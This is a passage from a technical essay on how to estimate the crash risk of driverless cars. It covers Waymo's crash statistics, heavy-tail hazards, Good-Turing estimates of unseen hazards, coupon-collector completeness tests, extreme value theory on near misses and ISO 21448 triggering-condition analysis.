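| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | about 3 | about 58 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | about 80 | about 437 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | about 183 | about 1,024 |

The counts are calculated from the percentages Waymo publishes. Its benchmark comes from police records and traffic volumes in the same counties, weighted toward the areas where its cars drive most. The difference between three serious crashes and the 58 expected is too large to be chance. The 95% confidence interval for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 would be 85% below the benchmark.

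The same data look less decisive city by city. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta because it had none in those cities. It drove 67 million miles in Los Angeles, enough for about ten serious crashes at the human rate. It drove 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, enough for about two, and at the human rate there would be a 15% chance of having none. The Atlanta result alone is therefore consistent with cars that are no safer than human drivers.

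Studies published outside Waymo's own website also find that its vehicles crash less often than human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) summarises two comparisons by Kusano and colleagues, published in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Over 7.1 million miles, Waymo's rate of crashes with a reported injury was 80% below the human rate, and its rate of crashes reported to the police was 55% below. Over 56.7 million miles, the largest reduction by crash type was for collisions between vehicles at intersections. Kusano works with Waymo, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, also found a police-reportable crash rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas and years.

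Insurance claims data help answer the objection that the human benchmark includes many old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general. It still had 86% and 90% fewer, respectively, than drivers of the latest generation of cars.

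Injury counts are biased in favour of driverless cars because an empty car has no occupants to injure, and Jang found that about half of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Occupancy accounted for about 42% of the difference between automated and human-driven vehicles in how often a fairly severe crash injured someone. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment are also 82% less frequent. This is a good answer. Empty seats also could not explain a 95% reduction in serious crashes, since many of the people at risk are outside the car.

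Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven enough miles to test fatal crashes separately. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) quotes Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who thinks that expanding fleets should be "magnitudes safer" than people. To show by the rule of three that its death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate, a fleet would have to drive 2.75 billion miles without a death, which would take about 14 years at Waymo's mid-2026 pace. Extreme value theory might give an earlier estimate based on near misses, but it requires further assumptions.

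The comparison also covers only surface streets, in five urban areas with hardly any snow. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that such studies can't support conclusions beyond the conditions they matched. They add that independent replication matters because the operator usually holds the best data and has an interest in the result. When California barred Waymo from its freeways in November 2026, the company pointed to its low crash rates. Those rates don't conflict with the state's decision, because the comparison excludes freeway miles and cars that drive into closed lanes without hitting anything don't change a crash rate.

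### The total rate and its causes

Crash statistics like these show how often cars crash overall, but not which combinations of conditions cause the crashes or how badly a car handles a combination it rarely meets.

In the earlier example, ice, low sun and heavy traffic coincided during one millionth of driving time if they were independent. A fleet with 271 million miles would have driven roughly 271 of them under all three conditions. Even if it drove those miles without a crash, the rule of three would only put an upper bound of about one per 90 miles on the crash rate under those conditions. The rule gives no bound for a combination the fleet has never driven in.

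Two fleets with the same number of crashes can have different problems. Suppose each fleet's own hazardous behaviour causes one crash per million miles. In fleet A, a single combination of conditions triggers all of these crashes. In fleet B, 1,000 different combinations each occur once per billion miles and lead to a crash every time. After 100 million miles, both fleets have had about 100 crashes, and both companies know their total crash rate to within about 20%.

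Company A has seen the same crash 100 times, so it can diagnose the cause, fix it and reduce its crash rate to zero. Company B has met each of its 1,000 combinations an average of 0.1 times. The chance that it has met any particular one is 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%, so it has seen about 95 of them. If it fixes all of those perfectly, its crash rate falls from 1 to 0.905 per million miles.

| Miles driven by fleet B | Combinations found | Crash rate removed | Years at 200 million miles a year |
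| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 million | 95 | 9.5% | 0.5 |
| 693 million | 500 | 50% | 3.5 |
| 2.3 billion | 900 | 90% | 11.5 |
| 4.6 billion | 990 | 99% | 23 |

The table's results for company B are optimistic because they assume that engineers understand each crash the first time, every repair works, and no repair creates a new hazard. The company also learns of each combination by having a crash.

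### Koopman's heavy tail

Koopman argues that real roads are more like fleet B. He describes a "heavy tail" of hazards, a huge number of events that are each very unlikely but together carry too much risk to ignore. He compares collecting driving data to buying a million lottery tickets to learn what a lottery pays. The tickets would give a good estimate of the small prizes but would almost certainly not include the jackpot.

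A more realistic fleet would have hazards of both kinds. Suppose that five common combinations each cause one crash per ten million miles, and 500 rare ones each cause one per billion. The total is again one per million miles. In the first 100 million miles, the fleet meets each common combination about ten times and finds about 48 of the rare ones. Fixing all of these removes 55% of the crash rate. The next 100 million miles reveal only rare combinations, and fixing those removes less than a tenth of the remaining crash rate. A company that extrapolated from its first round of repairs would wrongly expect to be nearly finished after two or three more.

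Koopman gives two further reasons to doubt that a company can make its system safe by fixing failures. Retraining a system on a failure doesn't always fix the problem, and a growing fleet meets rare events more often because it drives more. In his view, companies don't have to catch every rare case, but they must catch enough that people will accept the remaining risk. He thinks that is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all.

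The argument holds for any system whose hazards have such a tail, but Koopman gives no count showing that driverless cars' crashes have one. Most of the recalls described earlier involved fairly common situations. Much of the remaining crash rate may also have causes other than the automated system's weaknesses. Of Waymo's roughly 183 injury crashes, 88 were front-to-rear collisions between vehicles. Jang found that in rear-end crashes above a certain severity, automated vehicles were struck about eight times for every time they struck another vehicle. A better driving system could prevent only some of the crashes in which they were struck.

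### Estimating the share not yet seen

A company can partly check its own records for a heavy tail by counting the kinds of event it has seen exactly once. The statistician I. J. Good published this method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

Suppose a fleet has recorded *n* independent hazardous events and sorted them into kinds, and that kind *i* makes up a share *p*ᵢ of all such events in the long run. The missing mass is the share of future events that will be of kinds not yet observed. Kind *i* is absent from the record with probability (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*n*, so

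expected missing mass = Σ *p*ᵢ (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*n*.

Kind *i* appears exactly once with probability *n* *p*ᵢ (1 − *p*ᵢ)^(*n*−1). Adding these up over all kinds and dividing by *n* gives

expected number of kinds seen once / *n* = Σ *p*ᵢ (1 − *p*ᵢ)^(*n*−1).

The two sums differ only by one in the exponent, which hardly matters unless the record is very short. The number of kinds seen once, divided by the number of events, is therefore an estimate of the missing mass. The estimate also makes sense without algebra. An event removed at random from the record would have been new to the rest exactly when its kind appears only once, so the share of such events is a fair guide to how often the next event will be new.

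Company B has about 100 events. On average, about 90 of its combinations appear once, between four and five appear twice, and hardly any appear three times. The estimate of the missing mass is 90/100, or 0.9. The true value is also about 0.9, because 905 of the 1,000 equally common combinations remain unseen. With 100 events, the estimate is typically off by about 0.04. Company B can learn that most of its future crashes will be of new kinds without knowing how many combinations exist or what the unseen ones are.

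Company A has recorded one kind of event 100 times, so its estimate is zero, but it could still have other hazards. A kind that causes 3% of its crashes would be missing from a record of 100 events about 5% of the time. This is the rule of three applied to events instead of miles.

The estimate shows how much is missing but not what to look for or how severe it might be. It also requires identifying the cause of each event. A company with full logs can attempt this, but an outsider with only short public crash reports usually can't.

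### Collecting every category

A related method starts from a target. In the coupon-collector problem, a collector buys packets that each contain one random coupon and wants to know how many packets it will take to complete the set. With *Q* equally common coupons, the average is

*Q* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*Q*).

For company B's 1,000 combinations, this comes to about 7,500 events, or 7.5 billion miles if the company records the hazards without fixing any. Most of those miles are needed to encounter the last few combinations.

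In 2019, Hauer and colleagues applied the idea to driving data, treating scenario categories as the coupons. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*. The analyst measures how common each known category is, adds an imaginary category with a small chosen frequency, and scales the other frequencies down so that they all still sum to one. A computer then runs many simulations, each drawing scenarios at random until every category, including the imaginary one, has appeared. The required size of the data set is the number of draws that is enough in 95% of the simulations. If the real data set is at least that large, the analyst declares it complete for all categories more common than the imaginary one.

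Roßberg and colleagues applied this to drone recordings of German motorways. They took about 14,000 three-second excerpts, each showing one vehicle and up to eight neighbours. A neural network grouped similar excerpts into 64, 128 or 253 categories. The table gives the number of excerpts a complete data set would need.

| Known categories | Imaginary category: 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
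| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

Most of these figures are close to three divided by the frequency of the rarest category, or 3 × 100,000 in the last column. The jump in the first column, from 3,853 to 29,986, probably happened because the set of 128 already included a category with a frequency of about one in 10,000. Roßberg and colleagues think the results contradict Hauer's finding that the number of categories makes no difference, but the two are compatible if all the categories in Hauer's artificial data were more common than the imaginary one.

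The term "complete" overstates what the method can show. A sample of 3,000 scenarios has a 95% chance of including a particular category with a frequency of one in 1,000, but if many unknown categories are that rare, some will still be missing. Company B would need about 3,000 events to be 95% sure of meeting a given combination, and about 50 of the 1,000 combinations would then still be unmet. It would need about 9,900 events to be 95% sure of having met them all. The analyst must also choose the frequency of the imaginary category, whereas the Good-Turing estimate is calculated from the record itself.

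The motorway figures can't be converted into miles of driving, because Roßberg and colleagues balanced their data so that keeping the lane, changing left and changing right were about equally common, while real drivers mostly keep their lane. The categories also don't indicate danger, since most describe ordinary traffic.

### How the choice of categories changes the answer

The same roughly 14,000 motorway excerpts are more than enough for completeness at one in 1,000 when the network sorts them into 64 categories, but fewer than half the number needed when it sorts them into 128.

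Schallau and colleagues found an even wider range in simulated city driving. They recorded 100 five-minute runs with up to 200 cars each, analysed the traffic from every car's point of view, and obtained 113,767 short segments. When they classified the segments only by features of the road and how the car drove on it, the data covered 100% of the possible classes. When they added weather, time of day, traffic and other road users, the same data covered 26%, and 3,702 classes never appeared. Some of those may be impossible, either in general or for the simulator's simple drivers, who rarely overtook. In a classification of intermediate detail, 15 of the 175 observed classes accounted for three quarters of the segments. Ordinary traffic situations can therefore have a long tail, at least in simulation, but this doesn't establish that hazards do.

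Finer categories raise the Good-Turing estimate in the same way. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) studied recordings from motion sensors that people wore during activities such as walking. Sorting one set of 1,533 recordings by activity gave 14 categories. Adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of the movement gave 78, and a larger share of the data then fell into categories with too few examples. With still finer divisions, about 95% of the probability lay in categories seen fewer than five times. These results may understate the problem. Each five-second recording overlapped the next by half, so neighbouring recordings tend to fall into the same category and make it look better covered than independent samples would.

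An analyst could get almost any estimate of company B's missing mass by redrawing the categories. Sorting its 1,000 combinations into ten broad types, such as "pedestrian at night", would put about ten events in each type and bring the estimate to zero. Recording the colour of every nearby van would make each event unique and bring the estimate to one.

A sensible rule for reducing risk is to put two events in the same category if the same repair would prevent both. The earlier failures to detect people in yellow clothing then count as one category if retraining fixes them all. Under this rule, the missing mass is the share of future events that the repairs made so far would not prevent. Engineers can apply the rule only after testing the repairs, so an early estimate should include at least two versions of the categories, one coarse and one fine.

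### Whether rare combinations matter when the total is low

Waymo's cars had three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles, which puts the 95% upper bound on their rate at about 2.9 per 100 million miles, roughly a seventh of the human benchmark. The total includes crashes from causes that nobody has identified, so hidden combinations can't be causing many serious crashes. Someone choosing between a Waymo car and an average human driver on the same streets needs to know the total but doesn't need a list of causes.

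That objection is right if the system and the place where it drives don't change, crashes happen independently, and each crash does about the same harm. Driverless taxi services don't fully meet any of these conditions.

The cars' software changes often. Waymo pools the mileage from all its releases because, it says, dividing it up would weaken the statistics. Reimer objects that the cars on the road today may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles. At about four million miles a week, a release that stays in use for six weeks covers some 23 million miles. If it has no serious crashes in that time, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.13 per million miles on its serious crash rate, which is better than the human benchmark but more than ten times Waymo's pooled rate. Older miles still have some value because an update usually leaves most of the software unchanged, but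 how much depends on what changed, which outsiders can't see. The school bus failures, for example, began with a new release.

Expanding to a new city changes how often the combinations occur. Waymo's record is somewhat reassuring, since its injury crash rate varies only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles across its five areas, while the human benchmark varies from 1.95 to 6.71. But Waymo is preparing driverless service in Denver and plans to operate in London and Munich, which will bring snow and driving on the left. If ten of company B's 1,000 combinations involved snow and became 100 times as frequent in a new city, the crash rate there would be almost double the old one. The first 100 million miles elsewhere would probably have revealed only one of those ten.

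Because the cars are nearly identical, crashes can also come in clusters, as the entries into closed freeway lanes did. For example, a certain kind of storm might come once every five years on average and make 200 cars crash. For a fleet that drives 200 million miles a year, that averages 0.2 crashes per million miles, about the human rate for serious crashes. Yet the fleet would have a 45% chance of driving for four years without meeting the storm. The rule of three, applied to those 800 million crash-free miles, would give an upper bound more than 50 times lower than the true rate. The rule treats the miles as independent, but the fleet has had only four years in which a storm might have come.

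Clusters also distort the Good-Turing estimate. If each of company B's combinations always affected three cars at once, none would appear in its record only once, so the estimate would be zero even though 90% of the risk would still come from combinations the company had never met. An analyst should therefore count the three cars as one event when estimating the risk from combinations not yet met, and as three when adding up the harm.

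Crash rates don't fully reflect severity, because they give every crash in a category the same weight. Waymo classifies each crash by the worst injury in it, so a crash that seriously injures one person and a crash that kills ten both count once as "serious injury or worse". A combination that occurs once per billion miles and kills ten people each time would by itself cause ten deaths per billion miles, nearly as many as the 10.9 that Kalra and Paddock used as the human rate. A fleet that had driven 271 million miles would have had only a 24% chance of meeting it.

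## Estimating crash risk from near misses

A fleet may drive tens of millions of miles between serious crashes, but its cars brake hard or pass too close to something far more often. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, uses the extreme events in a record to estimate how often more extreme ones will happen. Engineers first used it to design structures. *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory* (Åsljung, 2017) gives the example of a sea wall that must last 100 years when the sea-level record covers only ten. The engineer fits a curve to the highest levels on record and reads off the level that the sea should exceed about once a century. In the same way, a curve fitted to a fleet's near misses can be used to estimate how often its cars will crash.

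### Measuring how close it was

Time to collision is the time left before two road users would collide if both kept the same speed and direction. When one car follows another at steady speeds, it equals the gap divided by the closing speed. For example, a car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of 2 seconds. Analysts usually record the lowest value in each encounter.

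Time to collision does not always reflect how dangerous an encounter is. A car following 3 metres behind another on a motorway, at exactly the same speed, has an infinite time to collision. Two encounters with the same value can also differ greatly in danger. A car 12 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of 1.2 seconds, and can avoid a crash by braking at 4.2 metres per second squared. A car 36 metres behind and closing at 30 metres per second also has 1.2 seconds, but would have to brake at 12.5 metres per second squared, which most cars cannot do.

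The brake threat number deals with the second problem by dividing the deceleration a car needs by the most it can achieve. If both cars can brake at 8 metres per second squared, the first has a brake threat number of 0.5 and the second has one of 1.6. Above 1, braking alone can't prevent the crash.

Salah, Li and Wang (2026) reviewed 56 sources in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* and concluded that no single near-miss measure is valid in all situations. Simple time to collision suits cars following one another, but crossing paths need a two-dimensional version. They also warn that tracking software can lose a road user behind an obstacle or confuse two road users. These errors are especially harmful when estimating crash risk, because the estimate depends on a few extreme values, and a false reading of 0.1 seconds would be one of them.

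### From near misses to crashes

Analysts can choose the extreme events in two ways. With block maxima, they divide the record into equal periods or single encounters and keep the worst value from each. The blocks must be long enough that most of these values are extreme, but short enough to leave enough of them to analyze. With peaks over a threshold, analysts keep every event beyond a chosen level, such as a time to collision under 1.5 seconds. This uses more of the data when several bad events happen close together, but analysts must avoid counting one long event several times.

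The theory concerns high values, so analysts put a minus sign in front of time to collision. A threshold of 1.5 seconds becomes −1.5, and a crash is at zero. The excess *z* is how far an event goes beyond the threshold, so a near miss of 1.1 seconds has an excess of 0.4. If the threshold is high enough, then under fairly mild conditions the excesses approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

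P(excess > *z*) = (1 + *ξz*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*), or e^(−*z*/*σ*) when *ξ* = 0.

The scale *σ* describes how quickly events become rarer beyond the threshold. The shape *ξ* describes the far end of the distribution. When *ξ* is positive, very extreme events remain fairly common, and when it is negative, no event can exceed the threshold by more than *σ*/|*ξ*|.

The crash rate is the rate of near misses multiplied by the chance that a near miss becomes a crash. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (De Gelder and Op den Camp, 2023) uses the same kind of product to calculate how extreme a traffic situation developers should expect at a given rate per hour.

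Suppose a fleet has 500 near misses under 1.5 seconds per million km, with a scale of 0.3. A crash has an excess of 1.5, which is five times the scale. With a shape of zero, the chance that a near miss becomes a crash is e^(−5), or 0.67%, which gives 3.4 crashes per million km. The table also includes a safer fleet with as many near misses but a scale of 0.15, so fewer of them are very close.

| Shape | Crashes per million km, scale 0.3 | Crashes per million km, scale 0.15 |
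| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 3.4 | 0.02 |
| +0.1 | 8.7 | 0.5 |

A small change in the shape parameter can greatly change the predicted crash rate. For the first fleet, raising the parameter from −0.1 to +0.1 multiplies the predicted rate by about 18. For the safer fleet, the same change moves the prediction from no possible crashes to one crash every two million km. A safer fleet requires the analyst to extrapolate further, which makes the prediction depend more on the shape parameter.

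Five hundred near misses are too few to estimate the shape parameter precisely. The standard error is about 1/√500, or 0.045, so if the best estimate is zero, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.09 to +0.09. Errors in the shape and scale estimates partly cancel out, leaving an interval of about 1.5 to 7.5 crashes per million km for the first fleet. This is only a little narrower than the interval from counting crashes, which is 0.6 to 8.8 for a count of three.

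Near misses improve the crash rate estimate more for the safer fleet. That fleet would probably have no crashes in a million km, and the rule of three would then give an upper bound of three crashes per million km. Using its near misses would lower the bound to about one, provided that the formula holds for crashes as well as near misses.

The predicted crash rate also depends on the time to collision that counts as a crash. At a closing speed of 36 km/h, a car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared can no longer stop in time once the time to collision falls below about 0.6 seconds. Unless it swerves, it will crash, so hardly any near misses have a minimum time to collision below 0.6 seconds. With the first fleet's scale and a shape of zero, moving the crash limit from zero to 0.6 seconds raises the prediction from 3.4 to 25 crashes per million km.

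This is a good reason to prefer the brake threat number, which reaches its limit when braking can no longer prevent a crash. Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson compared the two kinds of measure on a small set of driving data and found that the one based on an unavoidable collision gave more robust estimates. Åsljung and Fredriksson (2017) analysed more data in *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation* and again found that the choice of measure had a large effect on the conclusions.

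### Comparisons with real crashes

The larger data set came from a 250,000 km field test with human drivers, because no complete automated driving system was available. In *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, Åsljung estimated the rate of rear-end collisions from the near misses and found it reasonable given crash statistics.

But the same data allowed two different fits. *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Åsljung, 2022) reports that a fit to only the few most extreme events implied that these drivers were significantly safer than average. Åsljung's explanation is that they were trained test drivers. That is plausible, but an estimate close to the average crash rate would also have looked reasonable, so the comparison is a weak test of the method.

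Cavadas, Azevedo and colleagues (2018) used a driving simulator in *Road safety of passing maneuvers*, so they could compare their predictions with crashes by the same drivers. One hundred people drove along a two-lane country road and overtook slower cars. They completed 1,287 passes, hit an oncoming car nine times and hit the car they were passing twice. For each completed pass, the researchers measured the time to collision with the oncoming car when the driver returned to the lane. They fitted the model to the 463 passes with less than 1.5 seconds left and excluded the crashes.

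The best model predicted that 1.95% of such close passes would end in a head-on crash, and 9 of 472 (1.91%) did. The match is close, but with only nine crashes, any prediction between about 0.7% and 3.1% would have been consistent with the data. For collisions with the car being passed, the model predicted 0.33% and the observed share was 0.40%, based on two crashes. That match is weaker evidence because the researchers had chosen a rescaling of the data that improved the predictions.

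In *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety*, Anis, Li and colleagues (2024) used 20-second sensor recordings from Waymo's automated cars on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. The sensors recorded the position of surrounding traffic ten times a second. For each pair of vehicles in conflict, the researchers calculated a two-dimensional time to collision, assuming constant acceleration and steering, and kept the most extreme value in the 20 seconds.

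The preferred model allowed the effects of speed, acceleration and braking to vary. It scored 6% to 11% better than the alternatives on a statistical measure that combines closeness of fit with a penalty for complexity. This measure shows how well a model describes the near misses, but not whether it predicts the right number of crashes. The public recordings also lack exact places, dates and times, so matching them with local crash records would be hard. Because the recordings include the human drivers around the Waymo cars, the results describe risk in traffic rather than the safety of Waymo's driving system.

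Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025), in *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*, later studied 28 sites along one road in Miami. They represented each vehicle as a rectangle and included near misses with kerbs and central reservations as well as with other vehicles. They tested how well their model could tell higher-risk cases from lower-risk ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.75, for kerbs and central reservations at intersections, to 0.89, for other vehicles between intersections. Ranking cases this way is useful for deciding where to intervene first. But the score depends only on the order of the predictions, so a model that overestimated every risk tenfold could get the same result.

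Near misses may be more useful for detecting that a system has become worse than for establishing its exact crash rate. Åsljung simulated a fleet of cars with adaptive cruise control and emergency braking while other vehicles cut in ahead of them. When a system did not meet its safety target, a monitor based on near misses stopped it much sooner than one that counted failures. But the absolute numbers depended on the measure used. A measure that predicted the outcome by assuming both vehicles would keep their current acceleration registered four times as many failures as one calculated afterwards from what the vehicles actually did.

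### When two margins shrink together

Some crashes happen only when a short detection distance coincides with poor tyre grip. An analyst could fit one extreme value model to detection distance and another to tyre grip. To estimate how often a very short detection distance and very poor grip occur together, the analyst also has to know how the extremes of the two variables depend on each other.

A two-variable model estimates this dependence. It is commonly built with a copula, a function that describes how two quantities vary together separately from how each varies on its own. The important figure is tail dependence, roughly the chance that one quantity is extreme when the other is equally extreme. If each is extreme in 1% of encounters, both are extreme in 1 encounter out of 10,000 when they are independent, and in about 18 out of 10,000 when the tail dependence is 0.18.

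Ordinary correlation is a poor guide to whether two quantities will reach extreme values together. They can be closely related in everyday driving and almost unrelated at their extremes, or the reverse. For example, detection distance and tyre grip may have little to do with each other in mild weather, but wet snow can severely reduce both.

Cavadas and colleagues built such a model for overtaking, using the time to collision with the oncoming car and the time gap to the car just passed. A driver who hurries back into the lane to avoid the oncoming car may cut in too close to the other one. The ordinary correlation between the two times was weak, at 0.19, and the first two-variable model gave a tail dependence of 0.18. That model predicted that 1.4% of passes in which both times were short would end in a crash. A model with a different copula predicted 1.7%, and one that also took account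 of the drivers and the road predicted 1.9%, the same as the observed share. But the observed share was based on at most five crashes, and its 95% interval ran from 0.25% to 3.6%, so the data can't show which model is best.

The lack of data is worse on real roads. If wet snow falls during 0.1% of the first fleet's driving and doesn't change the rate of near misses, the fleet will have one near miss in wet snow for every two million km it drives in all weather. A two-variable model would then have to estimate the dependence between the variables mostly from near misses in other weather, where the shared cause is absent.

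### When a crash has no near misses leading up to it

Extrapolation assumes that crashes are the most extreme outcomes of the same process that produces near misses. Cavadas and colleagues call this an implicit assumption that the process is "sufficiently smooth" for predictions beyond the observed range. This assumption can hold even when conditions interact. In the earlier narrow-beam radar example, an automated car travelling around a curve at 100 km/h detects a slower car at 56 metres and then takes half a second to react. The slower the other car is, the harder the automated car has to brake.

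| Speed of the car ahead | Braking needed (metres per second squared) |
| --- | --- |
| 80 km/h | 0.3 |
| 60 km/h | 1.2 |
| 45 km/h | 2.4 |
| 39 km/h | 3.0 |
| 30 km/h | 4.1 |

If the system can brake at no more than 3 metres per second squared, it will hit the car doing 30 km/h. Before that, it will have many encounters that require braking at 1 or 2 metres per second squared, and some that require almost 3. An analyst could predict the crash from those figures alone, without knowing anything about the radar.

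Suppose the system fails to detect a lorry standing across the road because the lorry is pale and the sun is low. The car doesn't brake at all and hits the lorry at full speed. No series of increasingly hard stops precedes the crash. Even if the car had stopped for a thousand other lorries with plenty of room, those encounters would provide no information about this one.

Suppose this failure happens to the safer fleet in the example once every ten million km and always causes a crash. With a shape of zero, the estimate from its near misses is 0.02 crashes per million km, but the true rate is 0.12, more than five times higher. There is a 90% chance that the failure doesn't occur in one million km of data. More ordinary near misses would make the estimate more precise without correcting it. Even if the crash did occur, an analyst who fits the model only to near misses, as Cavadas and colleagues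 did, would leave it out.

The car will sometimes fail to detect something and miss it only by luck, for example when a pedestrian has just stepped out of its path. These would be the most valuable near misses, but the car's own log may not contain them. Calculating a time to collision requires the pedestrian's position, which the system does not have if it did not detect the pedestrian, so the drive will look uneventful in the log.

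Åsljung recognises that the measure should be above zero whenever there is a potential risk of failure, whatever the cause, and that checking for missed objects requires a dependable reference sensor. That sensor could be a second lidar on a test car or a unit beside the road, but it has to work in the conditions where the first one fails. Salah and colleagues note that lidar's range falls in heavy rain, fog and snow, so a reference lidar may also fail to detect a pedestrian in a snowstorm.

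A test can also exclude the process that leads to crashes. *Extreme value analysis for safety benefit estimation of adaptive cruise control (ACC)* used brake threat numbers from cars following one another on a test track, and found a rear-end crash extremely unlikely under normal car-following with adaptive cruise control. This estimate doesn't cover cases where the radar fails to detect the car ahead, because data from steady driving behind a clearly visible car contain no information about them.

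For some failures, researchers can choose a measure closer to the cause. *A Novel Approach for the Safety Validation of Emergency Intervention Functions* (2024) applies extreme value estimation to emergency systems that may intervene when they should not. The useful measure in this case is how close the system came to intervening wrongly, which may be visible in its internal calculations long before it brakes. *Risk Estimation for Perception Failures in Automated Driving*, a student thesis, tries extreme value models on the errors of a simulated object detector.

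A similar measure for the pale lorry might be the detector's confidence that something is there. If confidence falls gradually as the sun gets lower, the analyst can extrapolate to the point where the system ignores the lorry, but if it drops abruptly from high to zero, extrapolation fails again. The analyst also needs the system's internal records, which are not available to someone who can judge the system only as a black box.

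Time to collision also misses some hazards. A Waymo car that drove past a stopped school bus might never have had a low time to collision if no child stepped out, and one that drove into deep water was not about to collide with another road user.

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) reached a similarly mixed view in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*. With funding from the car parts supplier Continental, they assessed ten ways to reduce the driving needed to show that a system's remaining risk is acceptable. They found extreme value analysis very promising because its effect is measurable and it had needed much less driving than standard tests in earlier studies. The only serious threat to validity they identified was that the method's mathematical requirements might not be met. They could not assess this threat in general because it depends on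 the system, the data and the measure. They also found no established criteria for choosing the measure, and concluded that none of the ten approaches can fully replace field testing.

### Conditions and causes

Combining all near misses in one model can hide a small group that is much more dangerous than the rest, even when every crash has near misses leading up to it. Suppose a fleet has 500 near misses per million km, 490 in ordinary conditions with a scale of 0.15 and ten on wet nights with a scale of 0.6. If the shape is zero for both groups, the ordinary near misses lead to 0.02 crashes per million km and the wet-night ones lead to 0.82. An analyst who pooled all 500 and kept the shape at zero would estimate a scale of about 0.16 and predict only 0.04 crashes per million km, about a twentieth of the true rate.

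Analysts can avoid this mistake by adding covariates, recorded conditions that can change the model's parameters. With "wet night" as a covariate, the model can have a separate scale for those near misses. But with only ten events, if their average excess is 0.6, the 95% interval for the scale is about 0.35 to 1.25, which allows anything from 0.14 to 3 crashes per million km on wet nights. The covariate removes the bias, and the wide interval correctly reflects how little the fleet has encountered these conditions.

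Covariates can also show which circumstances are associated with closer encounters. In the overtaking experiment, drivers had less time left when the car they passed was faster, and men had less time left than women. Drivers had more time left on sharper curves, probably because they were more careful. The model describes the combined effect of the road and the driver's response, so this result doesn't show that curves themselves make overtaking safe. An automated system might respond to them differently.

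In the Miami study, relative speed and distance were among the strongest predictors of near misses between vehicles. But time to collision is calculated from speed and distance, so this result doesn't explain why the vehicles were too close or closing too fast.

A crash rate estimated from near misses doesn't identify a trigger either. In the earlier example, one combination of conditions caused all of fleet A's crashes, and 1,000 combinations caused fleet B's, but both fleets could have the same distribution of near misses and therefore the same estimate. Covariates help only if the data include the relevant condition, and finding out which conditions matter requires examining the individual events.

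Once engineers know the trigger, they can estimate the risk in a way that doesn't depend on near misses. Betschinske and colleagues describe a method, also found in ISO 21448, that splits the rate of hazardous behaviour into two factors:

rate of hazardous behaviour = rate of the trigger × P(hazardous behaviour, given the trigger).

Suppose a car meets a lorry standing across the road once every 100,000 km, and its developer wants to show that the car fails to detect one no more than once per 100 million km. By the rule of three, that would take 300 million km of driving without a failure. But the developer can measure how often such lorries occur with any cars that carry cameras, and then test its system on 3,000 such lorries. If the system detects them all, its chance of failing to detect one is below 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. If the developer also has 95% confidence in its upper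 limit for how often the lorries occur, it can multiply the two limits to get an upper limit for how often the car fails to detect one, with at least 90% confidence.

This method works even when a missed detection comes without warning, but the tests have to represent the lorries that cars meet on the road. A system that misses a pale lorry only when the sun is low behind it could pass all 3,000 tests if they were run at midday.

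## Tracing rare events in field data back to their conditions

A fleet's records may contain a few dozen odd events, such as a car braking late or failing to detect a vehicle, among millions of ordinary scenes. To explain these events, engineers have to find conditions they share, check that those conditions are less common in ordinary scenes, and establish that they cause the behaviour rather than accompany it. Wan (2025), in *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*, found no mature method for identifying triggering conditions systematically.

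Finding the events is the easiest part to automate. *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network trained to rank recorded traffic scenes by risk. On one data set, it ranked a hazardous scene above an ordinary one about 79% of the time. This saves people from watching every recording, but a risk score doesn't show which conditions made a scene risky.

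### From a surprising scene to a new condition

In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023) developed a method that combines statistics with expert judgement. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable is a node and arrows run from each variable to the ones it influences. Each node has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it.

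The researchers tried the method on a car with four lidars on its roof and a neural network that detected vehicles in the lidar data. Most of the recordings came from European motorways. Reference labels gave the true positions of surrounding vehicles, so the researchers could tell which ones the detector had missed.

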